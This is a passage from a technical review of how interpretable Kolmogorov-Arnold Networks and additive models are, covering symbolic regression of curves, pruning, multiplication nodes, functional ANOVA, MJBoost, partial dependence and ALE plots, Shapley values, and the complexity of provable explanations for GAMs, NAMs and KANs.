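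Converting curves to formulas adds another source of variation. The usual method takes each curve separately and picks the standard function that fits it best. But over a limited range, a sine, a parabola and an exponential can look almost the same. Sovrano, Losavio and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, found that small changes to the seed, grid or training could therefore change the chosen function. Their alternative tries each candidate inside the whole network, retrains briefly, and keeps the one that gives the lowest overall error. This reduced the median test error by up to 99.8% and usually gave more consistent formulas. The comparison may somewhat overstate the improvement, because the researchers switched off the usual method's preference for simple functions.

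*Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Small Language Models* (Alves and Vicente, 2026) reports the largest survey of edge functions so far, covering all 884,736 in a small language model. Their summary statistics barely changed between seeds. But when the grid went from 2 to 10 intervals, the share of the most active curves that a simple formula could fit fell from 97% to 13%, although the finer grid did not improve predictions.

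### Smaller networks

Defenders of KANs can reply that users should prune unnecessary curves before trying to read a network. Pruning removes paths, and a network with one hidden node is much easier to read than one with five.

Bagrow and Bongard (2026) give a more systematic version of this reply in *Optimized Architectures for Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*. They start with a network that is too large and give each curve a gate that training can close. Every layer also has its own output, and training chooses which one to use, so it can discard whole layers. The objective adds (log n)/n to the error for each curve or node that remains, where n is the number of cases. With 1,000 cases, a curve must lower the mean squared error by about 0.007 to be worth keeping. Closing gates alone did not give networks that were both compact and accurate, but combining it with the choice of depth gave much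 smaller networks that were at least as accurate as the alternatives.

Pruning can remove paths that training added unnecessarily, but not those the function requires. Without multiplication nodes, the smallest KAN for the product of two positive numbers adds their logarithms and still needs an outer curve to exponentiate the sum. Only an additive function can be represented without an outer curve.

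A very small network can even be harder to understand than a larger one. Liu and colleagues built a KAN by hand for the rule that combines two speeds in relativity, (u + v)/(1 + uv). It had five layers, one or two for each step of the arithmetic. Pruning a trained KAN gave a network with only two layers. In hindsight, they could explain why so few were enough:

(u + v)/(1 + uv) = tanh(artanh u + artanh v)

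Physicists call artanh u the rapidity, and rapidities add. A reader who knows this can interpret the height of the inner curve as a physical quantity, while other readers see only a curve that gets steeper towards the ends. The pruned network also had two hidden nodes where the identity needs only one, so a reader would still have had to guess the idea of using rapidities.

People can help by restricting the curves. In another physics example, the task was to find the boundary between two kinds of electron behaviour in a model material. The true boundary is αE + 2λ − 2 = 0, where E is the energy and α and λ describe the material. Liu and colleagues noticed that most of the trained curves were nearly straight or parabolic and allowed only those two shapes. The resulting formula was

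1.52E² + 21.06αE + 0.66E + 3.55α² + 0.91α + 45.13λ − 54.45 = 0

Dividing by 22.6 gives about 0.93αE + 2λ − 2.4 plus small terms, which is recognisably the right answer. The E² and α² terms are probably left over from writing αE as a combination of squares.

### Multiplication nodes

A more direct way to represent products is to let some nodes multiply their inputs instead of adding them. *KAN 2.0* introduced such nodes, and a KAN that had them, when trained on xy, used a single multiplication node with straight lines for both inputs. *SINDy-KANs* (2026), which uses KANs to find equations for systems that change over time, also uses multiplication nodes because the result is simpler and easier to interpret than a difference of squares.

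If a multiplication node outputs φ₁(x) · φ₂(y), changing x from a to b changes its output by

[φ₁(b) − φ₁(a)] · φ₂(y)

To find the effect of a change in x, a reader takes the difference between two values on the curve for x and multiplies it by the value of φ₂, the curve for y. The effect depends on y, as it must for a product, and the plots show how. If φ₂ is positive everywhere, the curve for x also shows the direction of the effect.

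One can still double φ₁ and halve φ₂, or flip the signs of both, without changing the output. Shifting a curve no longer leaves the output unchanged, because adding a constant to φ₁ adds a multiple of φ₂ to it.

A multiplication node fed directly by two inputs is a pair term, and one could draw it as a heat map. The reader learns about as much from it as from a GA2M, but from two curves instead of a grid. This advantage shrinks when the node multiplies hidden sums or when another curve follows it, because the effect of x then again depends on slopes that are not on its own plot.

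### Exact parts of the calculation

The curves in a KAN are exact in a sense that SHAP values and other explanations added after training are not, because each curve is the function that the network applies at that point. Anyone with all the plots can follow a single case from the inputs to the output without approximation, which is a real advantage when checking one prediction of a small network.

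However, an ordinary neural network can also be plotted exactly, with each weight as a straight line and each unit's ReLU as a curve, and nobody proposes reading those plots. Whether plots explain a model depends on how many curves there are and whether the hidden sums mean anything.

KANs seem to need fewer curves, at least on small formulas. Liu and colleagues tried a hybrid with ordinary weights on the connections and one learned curve at each node. On examples where the KAN's plots were easy to recognise, the hybrid's were much less readable. They suspect that the weights leave the curves too much freedom, though they describe these results as preliminary.

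## Can a model with interactions or depth be turned back into plots?

A model with interactions or depth can be partly turned back into plots. The functional ANOVA, which separates a GA2M's heat maps from its curves, works on any fitted model, however deep. It needs only the model's predictions and an input distribution to average over. What remains after removing the curves and pair effects involves three or more inputs together, and ordinary graphs can't show it.

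The method doesn't depend on how a model computes its predictions, so it avoids the arbitrariness of a KAN's inner plots. The two exact networks for xy, one with logarithms and one with squares, have different inner curves but the same functional ANOVA. However, the method's curves are averages, and how much they leave out varies widely.

### How much of a product fits on two curves

Suppose x and y are independent and evenly distributed between 1 and 2. Their product averages 2.25. Fixing x and averaging over y gives 1.5x, and subtracting the overall average gives the curve for x, which is 1.5x − 2.25, or 1.5(x − 1.5). The table compares this case with inputs that range from −1 to 1.

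| | Inputs from 1 to 2 | Inputs from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2.25 | 0 |
| Curve for x | 1.5(x − 1.5) | 0 |
| Curve for y | 1.5(y − 1.5) | 0 |
| Pair effect | (x − 1.5)(y − 1.5) | xy |
| Share of variance in the two curves | 98.2% | 0% |
| Share of variance in the pair effect | 1.8% | 100% |

The function is the same in both columns. If each input has mean μ and variance v, the curves account for 2μ²/(2μ² + v) of the variance, so their share is high when the mean is far from zero relative to the spread. "98% additive" therefore describes a model together with its inputs. Even at 98.2%, the curves can be well off for a particular case. At x = y = 1, they predict 0.75 instead of 1.

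### How MJBoost learns

For most models, these averages require a large number of predictions. Cheon and colleagues designed MJBoost, their boosted model that goes beyond pairs, so that the averages are easy to compute. Each boosting round adds one unit of the form

h(x) = g(φ₁(x₁) + φ₂(x₂) + … + φₙ(xₙ))

where g and all the φ curves are splines. This is an [n, 1, 1] KAN, or an additive model with a learned link. Before the first round, the program can also fit an ordinary spline GAM to capture the main effects. A round then works as follows:

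1. Compute the residuals of the current model, and choose up to 12 inputs for the new unit.
2. Choose starting versions of the inner curves. Every case now has a hidden sum z.
3. Keep the inner curves fixed and fit g by smoothing the residuals against z.
4. Keep g fixed and improve all the inner curves at once.
5. Alternate steps 3 and 4 three times, and keep the version with the lowest training error.
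6. Add 30% of the unit's output to the model.

Step 4 is harder than step 3 because the inner curves sit inside g. The program replaces g near each case's current sum with its tangent, which gives a new target for the sum:

target = z + (r − g(z)) / g′(z)

Here r is the residual. If g(z) = z², z = 2 and r = 5, the target is 2 + 1/4 = 2.25, and 2.25² is 5.06, close to 5. Fitting the inner curves to these targets is an ordinary additive regression. Each case has weight g′(z)², so cases where g is nearly flat have little influence on the fit, because changing the sum there would hardly change g. Both steps have closed-form solutions, so MJBoost doesn't need gradient descent.

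The result depends on the starting point. One candidate is an additive fit to the residuals, but that fit is flat for xy when the inputs range from −1 to 1. The program therefore also tries up to three linear combinations of inputs, called principal Hessian directions, along which the residuals curve most. For xy, these are x + y and x − y, and two units that square them can represent the product. Without these starting points, the error on seven development data sets rose by 4.1% on average.

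### Exact averages from one hidden sum

A unit depends on x₁ only through φ₁(x₁). To find the main effect of x₁, the program has to average g(φ₁(x₁) + rest), where "rest" is the sum of the other inner curves. That sum is a single number, so the program needs only its distribution. If the inputs are independent, the program can build this distribution by adding one input's contribution at a time, an operation called convolution.

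Take the unit max(0, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 1), where each input is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The sum x₂ + x₃ is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼. When x₁ = 0, the unit's output is 0, 0 or 1, which averages 0.25. When x₁ = 1, the output is 0, 1 or 2, which averages 1. The main effect of x₁ is therefore a step of 0.75. With ten such inputs, the other nine would have 512 combinations of values but only ten possible sums.

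Pair effects are computed the same way, but with two inputs fixed. A model's main effect for each input is the sum of its units' main effects for that input, so even a model with hundreds of units has one curve per input. The program puts the possible sums on a grid of 2,048 steps and uses no random sampling. On the test cases of 35 data sets, the main effects, pair effects and remainder added up to the prediction to within 0.0000004 in the units of the outcome.

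A KAN with one hidden layer also has this shortcut, because it is a sum of such units, one per hidden node. A second hidden layer usually removes it. Suppose the output is Φ(A(h₁) + B(h₂)), and both hidden sums contain x₂ and x₃. With x₁ fixed, h₁ and h₂ still vary together, so one needs their joint distribution to average Φ. For five hidden sums, a grid with 2,048 steps per axis would have about 3.6 × 10¹⁶ cells. In practice, one has to average over many inputs at once by sampling, so the curves are estimates. Deep KANs whose hidden sums share no inputs are an exception, because one can convolve the distributions layer by layer.

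Boosted trees also allow a shortcut, because each tree usually involves few inputs. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (Hiabu, Meyer and Wright, 2022) therefore treats the trees separately. If one tree uses two inputs and another uses three others, this takes 10 averages, compared with 31 if the trees are treated as one function of five inputs.

*Functional anatomy of Pythia-Herwig differences with Kolmogorov-Arnold networks* (2026) studies how two programs for simulating particle collisions differ in eight observable quantities. It avoids the problem of turning a deeper model back into plots by interpreting only an additive [8, 1] KAN. It also trains a deeper [8, 4, 1] KAN to check how much non-additive structure the additive one misses.

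### What MJBoost gains in accuracy

Cheon and colleagues first tested MJBoost on artificial functions that depended on only three to six of the eight inputs. Each data set had 3,000 training cases, with inputs between −1.5 and 1.5. The table gives the error as a fraction of the function's standard deviation, so a model that always predicts the mean scores 1.

| Function | Inputs | True share of main and pair effects | MJBoost | Its main and pair effects alone | EBM |
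|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential of a sum of curves | 3 | 97% | 0.017 | 0.185 | 0.206 |
| Exponential of a sum of curves | 6 | 90% | 0.053 | 0.327 | 0.372 |
| Sine of a sum of curves | 3 | 12% | 0.085 | 0.948 | 0.977 |
| Sine of a sum of curves | 6 | 6% | 0.091 | 0.970 | 0.984 |
| Product | 3 | 0% | 0.138 | 1.004 | 1.003 |
| Product | 6 | 0% | 0.823 | 1.017 | 1.004 |

Without its higher-order part, MJBoost does about as badly as the EBM, so its advantage comes from that part. But the exponential and sine functions are favourable tests because they have exactly the form of one MJBoost unit. The product function doesn't have that form, and MJBoost learns little of it when there are six inputs.

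The 35 regression tasks, which come from a public benchmark and have between 517 and 72,000 cases each, are a fairer test. Cheon and colleagues compared MJBoost with an EBM on default settings, including pair terms, and with LightGBM, a boosted-tree program they tuned separately for each task. MJBoost's error was on average 29% lower than the EBM's, but that average depends heavily on a few tasks where it was 75% to 94% lower. On the median task, it was 6% lower. Compared with LightGBM's, MJBoost's error was clearly lower on 10 tasks, clearly higher on 12, and about 1% higher on the median task. MJBoost also took almost twice as much computing time as the EBM and seven times as much as LightGBM.

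For classification, Cheon and colleagues compared log-loss, which penalizes confident wrong predictions most. On the 32 yes-or-no tasks, the median difference between MJBoost and the EBM was only 0.1%, but the EBM was clearly better on eight tasks and MJBoost on three. On 11 tasks with more than two classes, MJBoost was clearly better on four and clearly worse on three. One of its largest gains was in predicting whether a pair of scales tips left, tips right or balances, which depends on comparing two products of weight and distance.

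### A small share of variance can be a large error

In the fitted regression models, main effects accounted for a median of 95% of the prediction's variance, pair effects for 5.7% and the higher-order remainder for 0.8%. Main and pair effects together accounted for a median of 99.2%, so it seems a reader can ignore the remainder.

But error grows with the square root of variance, so leaving out 0.8% of the variance causes a typical error of 9% of the standard deviation. This hardly matters for noisy outcomes, because the model's own errors are much larger, and dropping the remainder raised the test error by a median of only 4.1%. It matters a great deal when there is little noise, as in the task of predicting the frame rate of video games from the game, the graphics card and other details. The standard deviation there is about 55 frames per second, and MJBoost's error is about 0.2. Dropping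 the remainder made the error about 21 times as large, or roughly 4.5 frames per second, although the squared error was still less than 1% of the variance.

The next table compares two other tasks, using one of the ten test splits for each.

| | Airfoil noise, decibels | House prices near Seattle, thousand dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Variance reproduced by main and pair effects | 84% | 99.4% |
| Error of the full MJBoost model | 1.10 | 100.2 |
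| Error of its main and pair effects alone | 3.41 | 104.1 |
| Error of an EBM | 1.55 | 105.3 |

Plots work better for the house-price model than for the model of an airfoil, a section of an aircraft wing. The house-price plots show that enlarging a house from 1,500 to 4,000 square feet adds $300,000 to the predicted price in the north of the area and $268,000 in the south. Still, predictions from the plots typically differ from the full model's by about $27,000 per house. For the airfoil, the plots alone are three times less accurate than the full model and much less accurate than an EBM.

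A high variance share therefore doesn't make the plots a substitute for the model in use. People who want to rely on the plots can test how accurate the main and pair effects are on their own, then deploy them as the model. That model is a GA2M, so its plots are exact. For the houses this would reduce accuracy by about 4%, but for the airfoil it would be better to train an EBM. People could instead keep the full model and show the remainder next to each prediction, so that users could see when the plots explain a case badly.

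### Partial dependence plots

Jerome Friedman introduced partial dependence plots in 2001, and they have become a standard way to draw curves for black-box models. To find the height of the curve at age 50, one sets every patient's age to 50, leaves their other inputs as they are, and averages the model's predictions. Hiabu and colleagues show that the result is a constant plus the main effect of age, when the main effect is defined by this kind of averaging. For a GAM without interactions, the plot is therefore the shape function, shifted up or down.

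For models other than GAMs, a partial dependence plot omits every interaction. The plot of x for the function xy is the line 1.5x when the inputs lie between 1 and 2, but it is flat when they lie between −1 and 1. In the second case, raising x from 0 to 1 can change the output by anything from −1 to +1, depending on y. Drawing a separate curve for each patient makes such interactions visible. In a GAM, these curves are parallel on the scale of the score, because the effect of one feature does not depend on the others. If the curves cross or spread out, their average hides an interaction.

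*Beyond Additive Decompositions* (Liu and Hiabu, 2026) proposes a model for which averaging loses less information. The model adds and subtracts products of positive one-input curves. In a product such as a(x) · b(y), averaging over y only multiplies a(x) by a constant, so the product's partial dependence plot shows the exact shape of a(x), even if x and y depend on each other. The curves have to be positive because the constant could otherwise be zero, as it is for xy when both inputs range from −1 to 1. But a reader has to examine each product separately and then combine them, because a partial dependence plot of the whole model would mix the products again.

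### Shapley values as shares of interactions

SHAP values also consist of the parts of a functional decomposition. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that the SHAP value of input 1 is

f₁ + ½ · (pair effects that include input 1) + ⅓ · (three-way effects that include it) + …

SHAP divides each interaction equally among its inputs. A GAM has no interactions to divide, so SHAP returns its shape functions. For any other model, a SHAP value combines main effects with interactions, and nobody can recover the parts from the total.

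An input's main effect and its share of the interactions can also cancel in its SHAP value. Hiabu and colleagues consider the function x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂, where both inputs have mean 0 and variance 1 and their correlation is 0.3. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −0.7, the main effect of x₁ is +0.4 and its half of the pair effect is −0.4, so its SHAP value is 0 even though x₁ affects the output.

Bordt and von Luxburg's remedy is n-Shapley values, a series of increasingly detailed explanations. With n = 2, the explanation lists pair effects separately and divides only interactions of three or more features among the lower-order terms. If n is at least the highest order of interaction in the model, nothing is left to divide, and the explanation is a complete additive decomposition. In this sense, every model is a GAM if interaction terms can be of any order.

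Even so, not every model is readable, and high-order terms are also hard to estimate. Bordt and von Luxburg tested their method on checkerboard patterns, using up to a million samples for each average. They could estimate a three-way pattern precisely, but could only detect that a seven-way pattern existed. With too few samples, the estimates included lower-order effects that were not in the function.

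### When inputs depend on each other

All these averages become harder to interpret when inputs are correlated. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) warns that partial dependence plots may then use physically implausible combinations of inputs. Setting everyone's age to 50, for example, creates 50-year-olds with the medical history of a 90-year-old. The training data contain no such patients, so a flexible model's predictions for them can be almost anything.

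*Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) shows that a partial dependence plot can be misleading even when the model predicts well. In its example, the outcome is x₁ + x₂², and the 200 data points lie close to the line x₂ = x₁. A decision tree with 100 leaves fits these data well, but its partial dependence plot for x₁ is far too high at small values of x₁. The plot's average there includes predictions for points with a small x₁ and a large x₂, where the tree has no data and overestimates the outcome. Neural networks trained on noisy versions of the data predicted almost as well as the noise allowed, yet many of their partial dependence plots were also badly wrong.

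Apley's alternative is the accumulated local effects (ALE) plot. The method divides the range of x₁ into short intervals. For each case in an interval, it computes how much the prediction changes when x₁ moves from one end of the interval to the other, then averages these changes within the interval. Adding up the averages from left to right gives the curve. Each case moves only a short distance, so the method stays close to real data. In the example, it recovers the straight line for x₁ and the parabola for x₂ quite accurately.

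For models with interactions, the methods disagree even if the model is correct everywhere. Take xy again, where x and y follow bell curves with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9:

| Method | Curve for x |
|---|---|
| Partial dependence, centred | 0 everywhere |
| Accumulated local effects | 0.45(x² − 1) |
| Functional ANOVA for dependent inputs | about 0.5(x² − 1) |

For the ALE curve, the local effect of x on xy is y, which averages 0.9x at a given x, and accumulating 0.9x gives 0.45x². (Apley's formula gives twice this because it omits the ½ from the integration.) The functional ANOVA curve is similar because y is nearly equal to x, so xy is close to x², and each input gets half. Together, the functional ANOVA curves for x and y explain 98.9% of the variance, but they would explain none if the inputs were independent. They also work only for realistic inputs. At x = 2 and y =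 −2, the constant and the curves give about 3.9, while the product is −4. Apley doubts that main effects mean much when inputs are dependent and interact strongly, and advises looking at the pair effects too.

Variance shares also become harder to interpret because they may not add up to 100%. In this example, each curve accounts for 27% of the variance and the pair effect for 1%, a total of about 56%. The other 44% comes from the two curves rising and falling together, so it belongs to neither one alone. The shares in MJBoost's results do not always add up to 100% either.

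The decomposition is difficult to compute when inputs are dependent, because each pair effect must still average zero for every value of either input and simple averaging no longer ensures this. *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm* (Bénard, 2025) computes it for boosted trees and random forests by using the intervals into which each tree already divides its inputs. Within these intervals, both the tree and the approximated input distribution are constant, so the problem reduces to least squares. Bénard finds that the standard SHAP program for trees produces similar but noisier curves, in which main effects can mix with interactions.

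Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, extend the decomposition to any model with continuous inputs on a bounded range. They divide polynomials by the density of the inputs to get building blocks that meet the condition on pair effects, then fit the blocks' weights to the model's predictions. On six data sets, main and pair effects reproduced at least 85% of the variance in the predictions of boosted trees, neural networks, EBMs and NAMs. Some of the missing variance is due to the limits of the polynomials, since the reconstruction reached only 94% for a NAM trained on California house prices, even though a NAM consists entirely of main effects.

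MJBoost instead averages as if all inputs were independent. In the airfoil data, a longer wing section develops a thicker layer of slowed air along its surface, but MJBoost's averages include long sections with thin layers. This may be why its main and pair effects did so much worse than an EBM. MJBoost's effects are the best approximation using main and pair effects when inputs are independent, whereas the EBM fits its curves and heat maps to the combinations that occur in the data.

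One can also fit curves and heat maps directly to a black box's predictions. Maximum Interpretation Decomposition, the method in *midr* (2025), chooses the ones that leave the smallest share of the model's variation unexplained. A best set always exists, but it may not be unique, so two correct runs could produce different plots.

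## Which explanations can be computed with proof, and for which models?

Curves and averages describe a model as a whole, but people often want an explanation of one prediction. A rejected loan applicant may ask which facts determined the decision, or what would need to change to reverse it. Such questions have exact answers, and a program can sometimes find one and prove it correct. This is often fast for a sum of curves, but interaction terms and hidden layers can make it impractical.

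### Exact questions about a prediction

Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, worked out how hard several such questions are to answer for GAMs. Most of them concern a model that predicts the positive class if its score is at least 0 and the negative class otherwise.

- Sufficient explanation: which inputs fix the prediction? A set of inputs is sufficient if the prediction stays the same whatever values the other inputs take. The aim is to find the smallest such set.
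- Contrastive explanation: what is the smallest number of inputs that would have to change to alter the prediction?
- Shapley values: what is each input's share of the prediction?
- Redundancy: is there an input that never affects the prediction, in any case at all?

A sufficient explanation guarantees the prediction whatever values the other inputs take, including combinations that never occur, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience. This makes the guarantee strong, but the explanation may contain more inputs than realistic cases require.

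Computer scientists classify such problems by how the work grows with the size of the model. A problem is solvable in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of that size, such as its square. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly, as with a completed sudoku. A coNP-hard problem is at least as hard as establishing that any such problem has no solution, and a #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting all the solutions. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any of these hard problems, and most researchers believe none exists. The labels describe the worst case, so a problem may still be easy for a particular model.

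### Why sorting works for a sum of curves

Suppose a model with three inputs, A, B and C, gives a case a score of 1.0. To "free" an input means to let it take any value. Freeing A can lower the score by up to 0.3, freeing B by up to 0.5, and freeing C by up to 0.9.

If you free the features with the smallest drops first, A and B together lower the score by at most 0.8. The score stays at 0.2 or above, so the prediction cannot change, and C alone is a sufficient explanation. If you free C first, the score can fall to 0.1. Freeing A as well could take it to −0.2, and freeing B instead could take it to −0.4, so both have to stay fixed. The set of A and B is also sufficient, and it is subset-minimal, meaning that neither feature can be left out. But it is twice as large as C alone, which is cardinally minimal.

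Freeing the inputs with the smallest drops first always gives a smallest explanation. If a sufficient explanation fixes A and frees C, then fixing C and freeing A instead makes the total drop 0.6 smaller, so the new explanation is also sufficient and has the same size. Repeating such swaps turns any smallest explanation into one that fixes the inputs with the largest drops.

A contrastive explanation uses the opposite order. Changing one input can lower the score by at most 0.9, which isn't enough to make it negative. Changing C and A together can lower it by 1.2, which is enough, so the prediction changes only if at least two inputs change.

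Sorting works because each curve's lowest point doesn't depend on the other inputs, so the worst-case drops add up. If A and B shared a pair term, freeing both might lower the score by 1.2, even though freeing them separately lowers it by only 0.3 and 0.5. C would then no longer be sufficient, which can't be inferred from the three separate drops. A program might have to test sets of inputs instead of single inputs, and 20 inputs form about a million sets.

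### Which questions are easy for which GAMs

The table summarizes the results of Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz. "Easy" means polynomial time. The first column of results covers inputs that take only a few values, such as yes or no.

| Question | Any GAM, few values per input | Splines, continuous inputs | NAMs and EBMs, continuous inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a given set sufficient? | Easy | Easy | coNP-hard |
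| Smallest sufficient explanation | Easy | Easy | coNP-hard |
| Fewest changes | Easy | Easy | NP-hard |
| Shapley values of a numerical prediction | Easy | Easy | #P-hard |
| Shapley values of a predicted class | #P-hard | #P-hard | #P-hard |
| Is an input redundant? | coNP-hard | Easy | coNP-hard |

For sufficient and contrastive explanations, the only difficult step is finding the highest or lowest point of each curve. A cubic spline can turn only where its slope is zero, and a program can find those points by solving a quadratic equation for each piece. If a feature has only a few possible values, the program can try them all.

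A neural network with one input can be much harder to search. Two ReLU units can produce a tent-shaped curve, and each further layer of two units can double the number of tents. Fifty such layers could produce a curve with about 10¹⁵ straight pieces, though trained networks are rarely so extreme. A graph of such a curve drawn from 1,000 points would miss nearly all of its peaks and dips.

The hardness result for EBMs should not worry users of standard software. A standard EBM's curve has at most one more step than its trees have splits, so a program can find the lowest step by checking each one. The result presumably relies on a more general kind of tree. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz recommend dividing inputs into intervals because it moves a model into the table's first column. Many GAM programs already do this. Dividing inputs also works for a NAM if the modeller replaces each subnetwork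 with a lookup table and deploys the tables as the model.

Shapley values are easy to compute for an additive model's numerical prediction because they are the values of the centred shape functions at the given input. They are harder to compute for a predicted class, which depends on whether the score is above or below zero, because they then depend on how many combinations of the other inputs put the score on each side of that cut-off. In practice, one can avoid this difficulty by computing Shapley values for the log-odds score instead of the class.

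Rounding also helps if each input has few values. Twenty yes-or-no inputs have about a million combinations, but if the contributions are rounded to two decimal places and the score lies between −10 and 10, there are at most 2,001 possible totals. A program can add one input at a time and count how many combinations lead to each total, much as MJBoost does for its averages.

Redundancy is the only question that continuous inputs make easier to answer. If the score can cross zero, the other inputs can bring it as close to zero as one likes, so any variation in a continuous curve will change some prediction. A redundant input must therefore have a flat curve, which is easy to check for a spline. With yes-or-no inputs, the score moves in jumps. An input with a small effect matters only if some combination of the others brings the score close enough to zero, and finding out may require checking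 every combination.

Additivity helps only to a limited extent when the curves themselves are hard to search. With continuous inputs, most of these questions are in the same complexity class for a NAM as for an ordinary neural network. The exception is finding the smallest sufficient explanation, which is easier for a NAM because its inputs can be sorted.

### Proven explanations for NAMs

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, turned the sorting argument into a working algorithm. It relies on a verifier, a program that either proves that a network's output stays above a given level for every input in a region or reports that it doesn't. Each freed input may move only a limited distance from its current value. For a positive prediction, the steps are:

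1. For each subnetwork, compute rough lower and upper bounds on the lowest value its curve can reach.
2. Use the verifier to test whether the curve stays above the midpoint of these bounds. If it does, the midpoint becomes the new lower bound, and otherwise it becomes the new upper bound. Ten such tests shrink the interval about a thousandfold.
3. Stop when the intervals for the different inputs' drops no longer overlap, and sort the inputs by drop.
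4. Find how many of the smallest drops one can free at once, again by repeated halving. Each test is a verifier query on the whole model.

With 30 inputs, the last step takes about five queries instead of 30. Halving would not work if the inputs were in an arbitrary order, because the search could stop at an input with a large drop and miss later inputs with small drops. The subnetworks are independent, so the program can process them in parallel. If two drops are almost equal, separating them takes more queries, but the number of queries still grows at most linearly with the size of the model.

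This doesn't contradict the hardness result, since each query is NP-hard in general. The algorithm keeps the number of queries low and runs most of them on small networks with one input.

The researchers compared their algorithm with the usual approach, which tries to free inputs one at a time in a fixed order and guarantees only a subset-minimal explanation. They also tested a version of their algorithm that replaces every verifier query with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. The table shows the average number of inputs per explanation and the average run time.

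| Method | Breast cancer | Credit | Home-equity loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| New algorithm | 4.0 inputs, 36 s | 3.8 inputs, 133 s | 5.6 inputs, 318 s |
| One at a time, in listed order | 16.6 inputs, 635 s | 12.4 inputs, 474 s | 15.6 inputs, 146 s |
| One at a time, by sensitivity | 16.3 inputs, 637 s | 3.8 inputs, 408 s | 9.5 inputs, 250 s |
| Sampling | – | 2.7 inputs, 5 s | 3.0 inputs, 7 s |

The new algorithm gives the shortest proven explanations on all three data sets, though ordering by sensitivity does almost as well on the credit data. The new algorithm is slower than both alternatives on the home-equity data. Five minutes per loan application is acceptable for an audit but too slow for a website.

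Sampling is far faster and gives even shorter explanations, but most are wrong. The verifier confirmed only 31% on the credit data and 25% on the home-equity data. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues attribute this to peaks and dips that fall between the samples. Their example plot shows a curve on which every sampled point is harmless, but a narrow dip between two points is deep enough to reverse the prediction. Missed dips may not explain all the failures, because the final test frees many inputs at once and 1,000 samples cover that space very thinly. Adding up the lowest sampled value of each curve would be a fairer test of the plots, and would probably fail less often.

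In the other example, which does not depend on a hidden dip, small changes in the fifteenth or eighteenth input can reverse a loan applicant's positive prediction. Someone who looks only at the applicant's current position on each curve might miss this and conclude that the first input alone guarantees the prediction. The reader can see the risk only by checking how each curve behaves on either side of the applicant's value.

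### What pair terms change

With pair terms, even checking whether a given set of inputs is sufficient can be hard. Suppose each yes-or-no input stands for a point in a network, and each link between two points i and j adds the pair term −(xᵢ − xⱼ)² to the score, which is −1 if the two inputs differ and 0 if they are equal. Finding the lowest possible score then means dividing the points into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. This is the maximum-cut problem, which is NP-hard. In a GAM with yes-or-no inputs, the same check only requires adding up the drops.

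Finding the smallest sufficient explanation is harder still. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) prove that this problem is as hard for NAMs with interaction terms of some fixed order as it is for unrestricted neural networks. Under standard assumptions, any method then needs more than a polynomial number of verifier queries in the worst case. That order may be larger than two, so the theorem doesn't establish the same hardness for GA2Ms. But the maximum-cut argument already rules out a polynomial-time method for GA2Ms in general, unless P = NP.

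Refaeli and colleagues offer two ways around the problem. The first is to restrict which inputs interact. If A shares a term with B, and B shares one with C, all three belong to the same group. Different groups share no terms, so their worst-case drops add up, as those of single inputs do in a GAM. For a group of four inputs, the method computes a drop for each of the 16 sets of inputs that could be freed. An optimization program then chooses one set per group to keep as few inputs fixed as possible while the total drop stays within the score. Simple sorting no longer works, because the drop for two inputs in the same group is not the sum of their separate drops.

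The other way is to use a stricter definition, called strong sufficiency, which lets a shared input take a different value in each term. Their example has two pair terms that share the input x₂, with x₁ and x₃ fixed:

| | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Term for x₁ and x₂ | −2 | 3 |
| Term for x₂ and x₃ | 3 | −2 |
| Score | 1 | 1 |

The score is 1 for both values of x₂, so x₁ and x₃ are a sufficient explanation. Strong sufficiency also covers the impossible case where x₂ is 0 in the first term and 1 in the second. The score is then −4, so this explanation is not strongly sufficient. Any strongly sufficient explanation is also sufficient in the ordinary sense, but it may include more features than necessary.

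The researchers tested both approaches on nine data sets, allowing freed inputs to move by up to 0.1. With separate groups, their explanations were smaller on average than those from either one-at-a-time method on every data set, and their program was fastest on seven. On the home-equity data, an explanation contained 21% of the inputs and took 12 minutes, while explanations from the other two methods contained 55% and 62% and took about 50 minutes or more. When the model included every pair term and explanations had to meet strong sufficiency, the new method was fastest on eight data sets but gave the smallest explanations on only four.

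Restricting the groups lowered accuracy by at most 1.1 percentage points compared with the models that had every pair term, and on the home-equity data it raised accuracy by 1.6 points. This gives modellers another reason to choose few pair terms, besides having fewer heat maps to read. Larger groups quickly become a problem. On bike-rental data, the program solved every case with terms of order two and three, but had much more difficulty with order four, where groups could contain six inputs.

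### Bounds for KANs

Much less is known about KANs, whose verification Schwartz, Nagesh and colleagues (2026) call "relatively unexplored" in *Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions*. Existing work mostly computes bounds on a KAN's output, which could help compute sufficient explanations.

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, follows the network layer by layer. Meymani and Razavi-Far (2026), in *KAN-Robust-Bench*, give the formulas. If each input xᵢ lies in a known interval, then

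lowest hⱼ = Σ (lowest value of φⱼᵢ on its interval)

highest hⱼ = Σ (highest value of φⱼᵢ on its interval)

The resulting interval for each hidden sum becomes the input to the next layer. The bounds are exact in the first layer, for the same reason that worst-case drops add up in a GAM. They can be looser in later layers because the method ignores that hidden sums share inputs.

The method gives different bounds for the two exact KANs for the product xy. If x and y lie between 1 and 2, the product lies between 1 and 4. In the network exp(log x + log y), the hidden sum lies between 0 and 1.39, so the method gives exactly 1 to 4. In the network ½(x + y)² − ½(x² + y²), the first part lies between 2 and 8 and the second between −4 and −1, so the method gives −2 to 7. It can therefore prove that the output is positive only for the first network.

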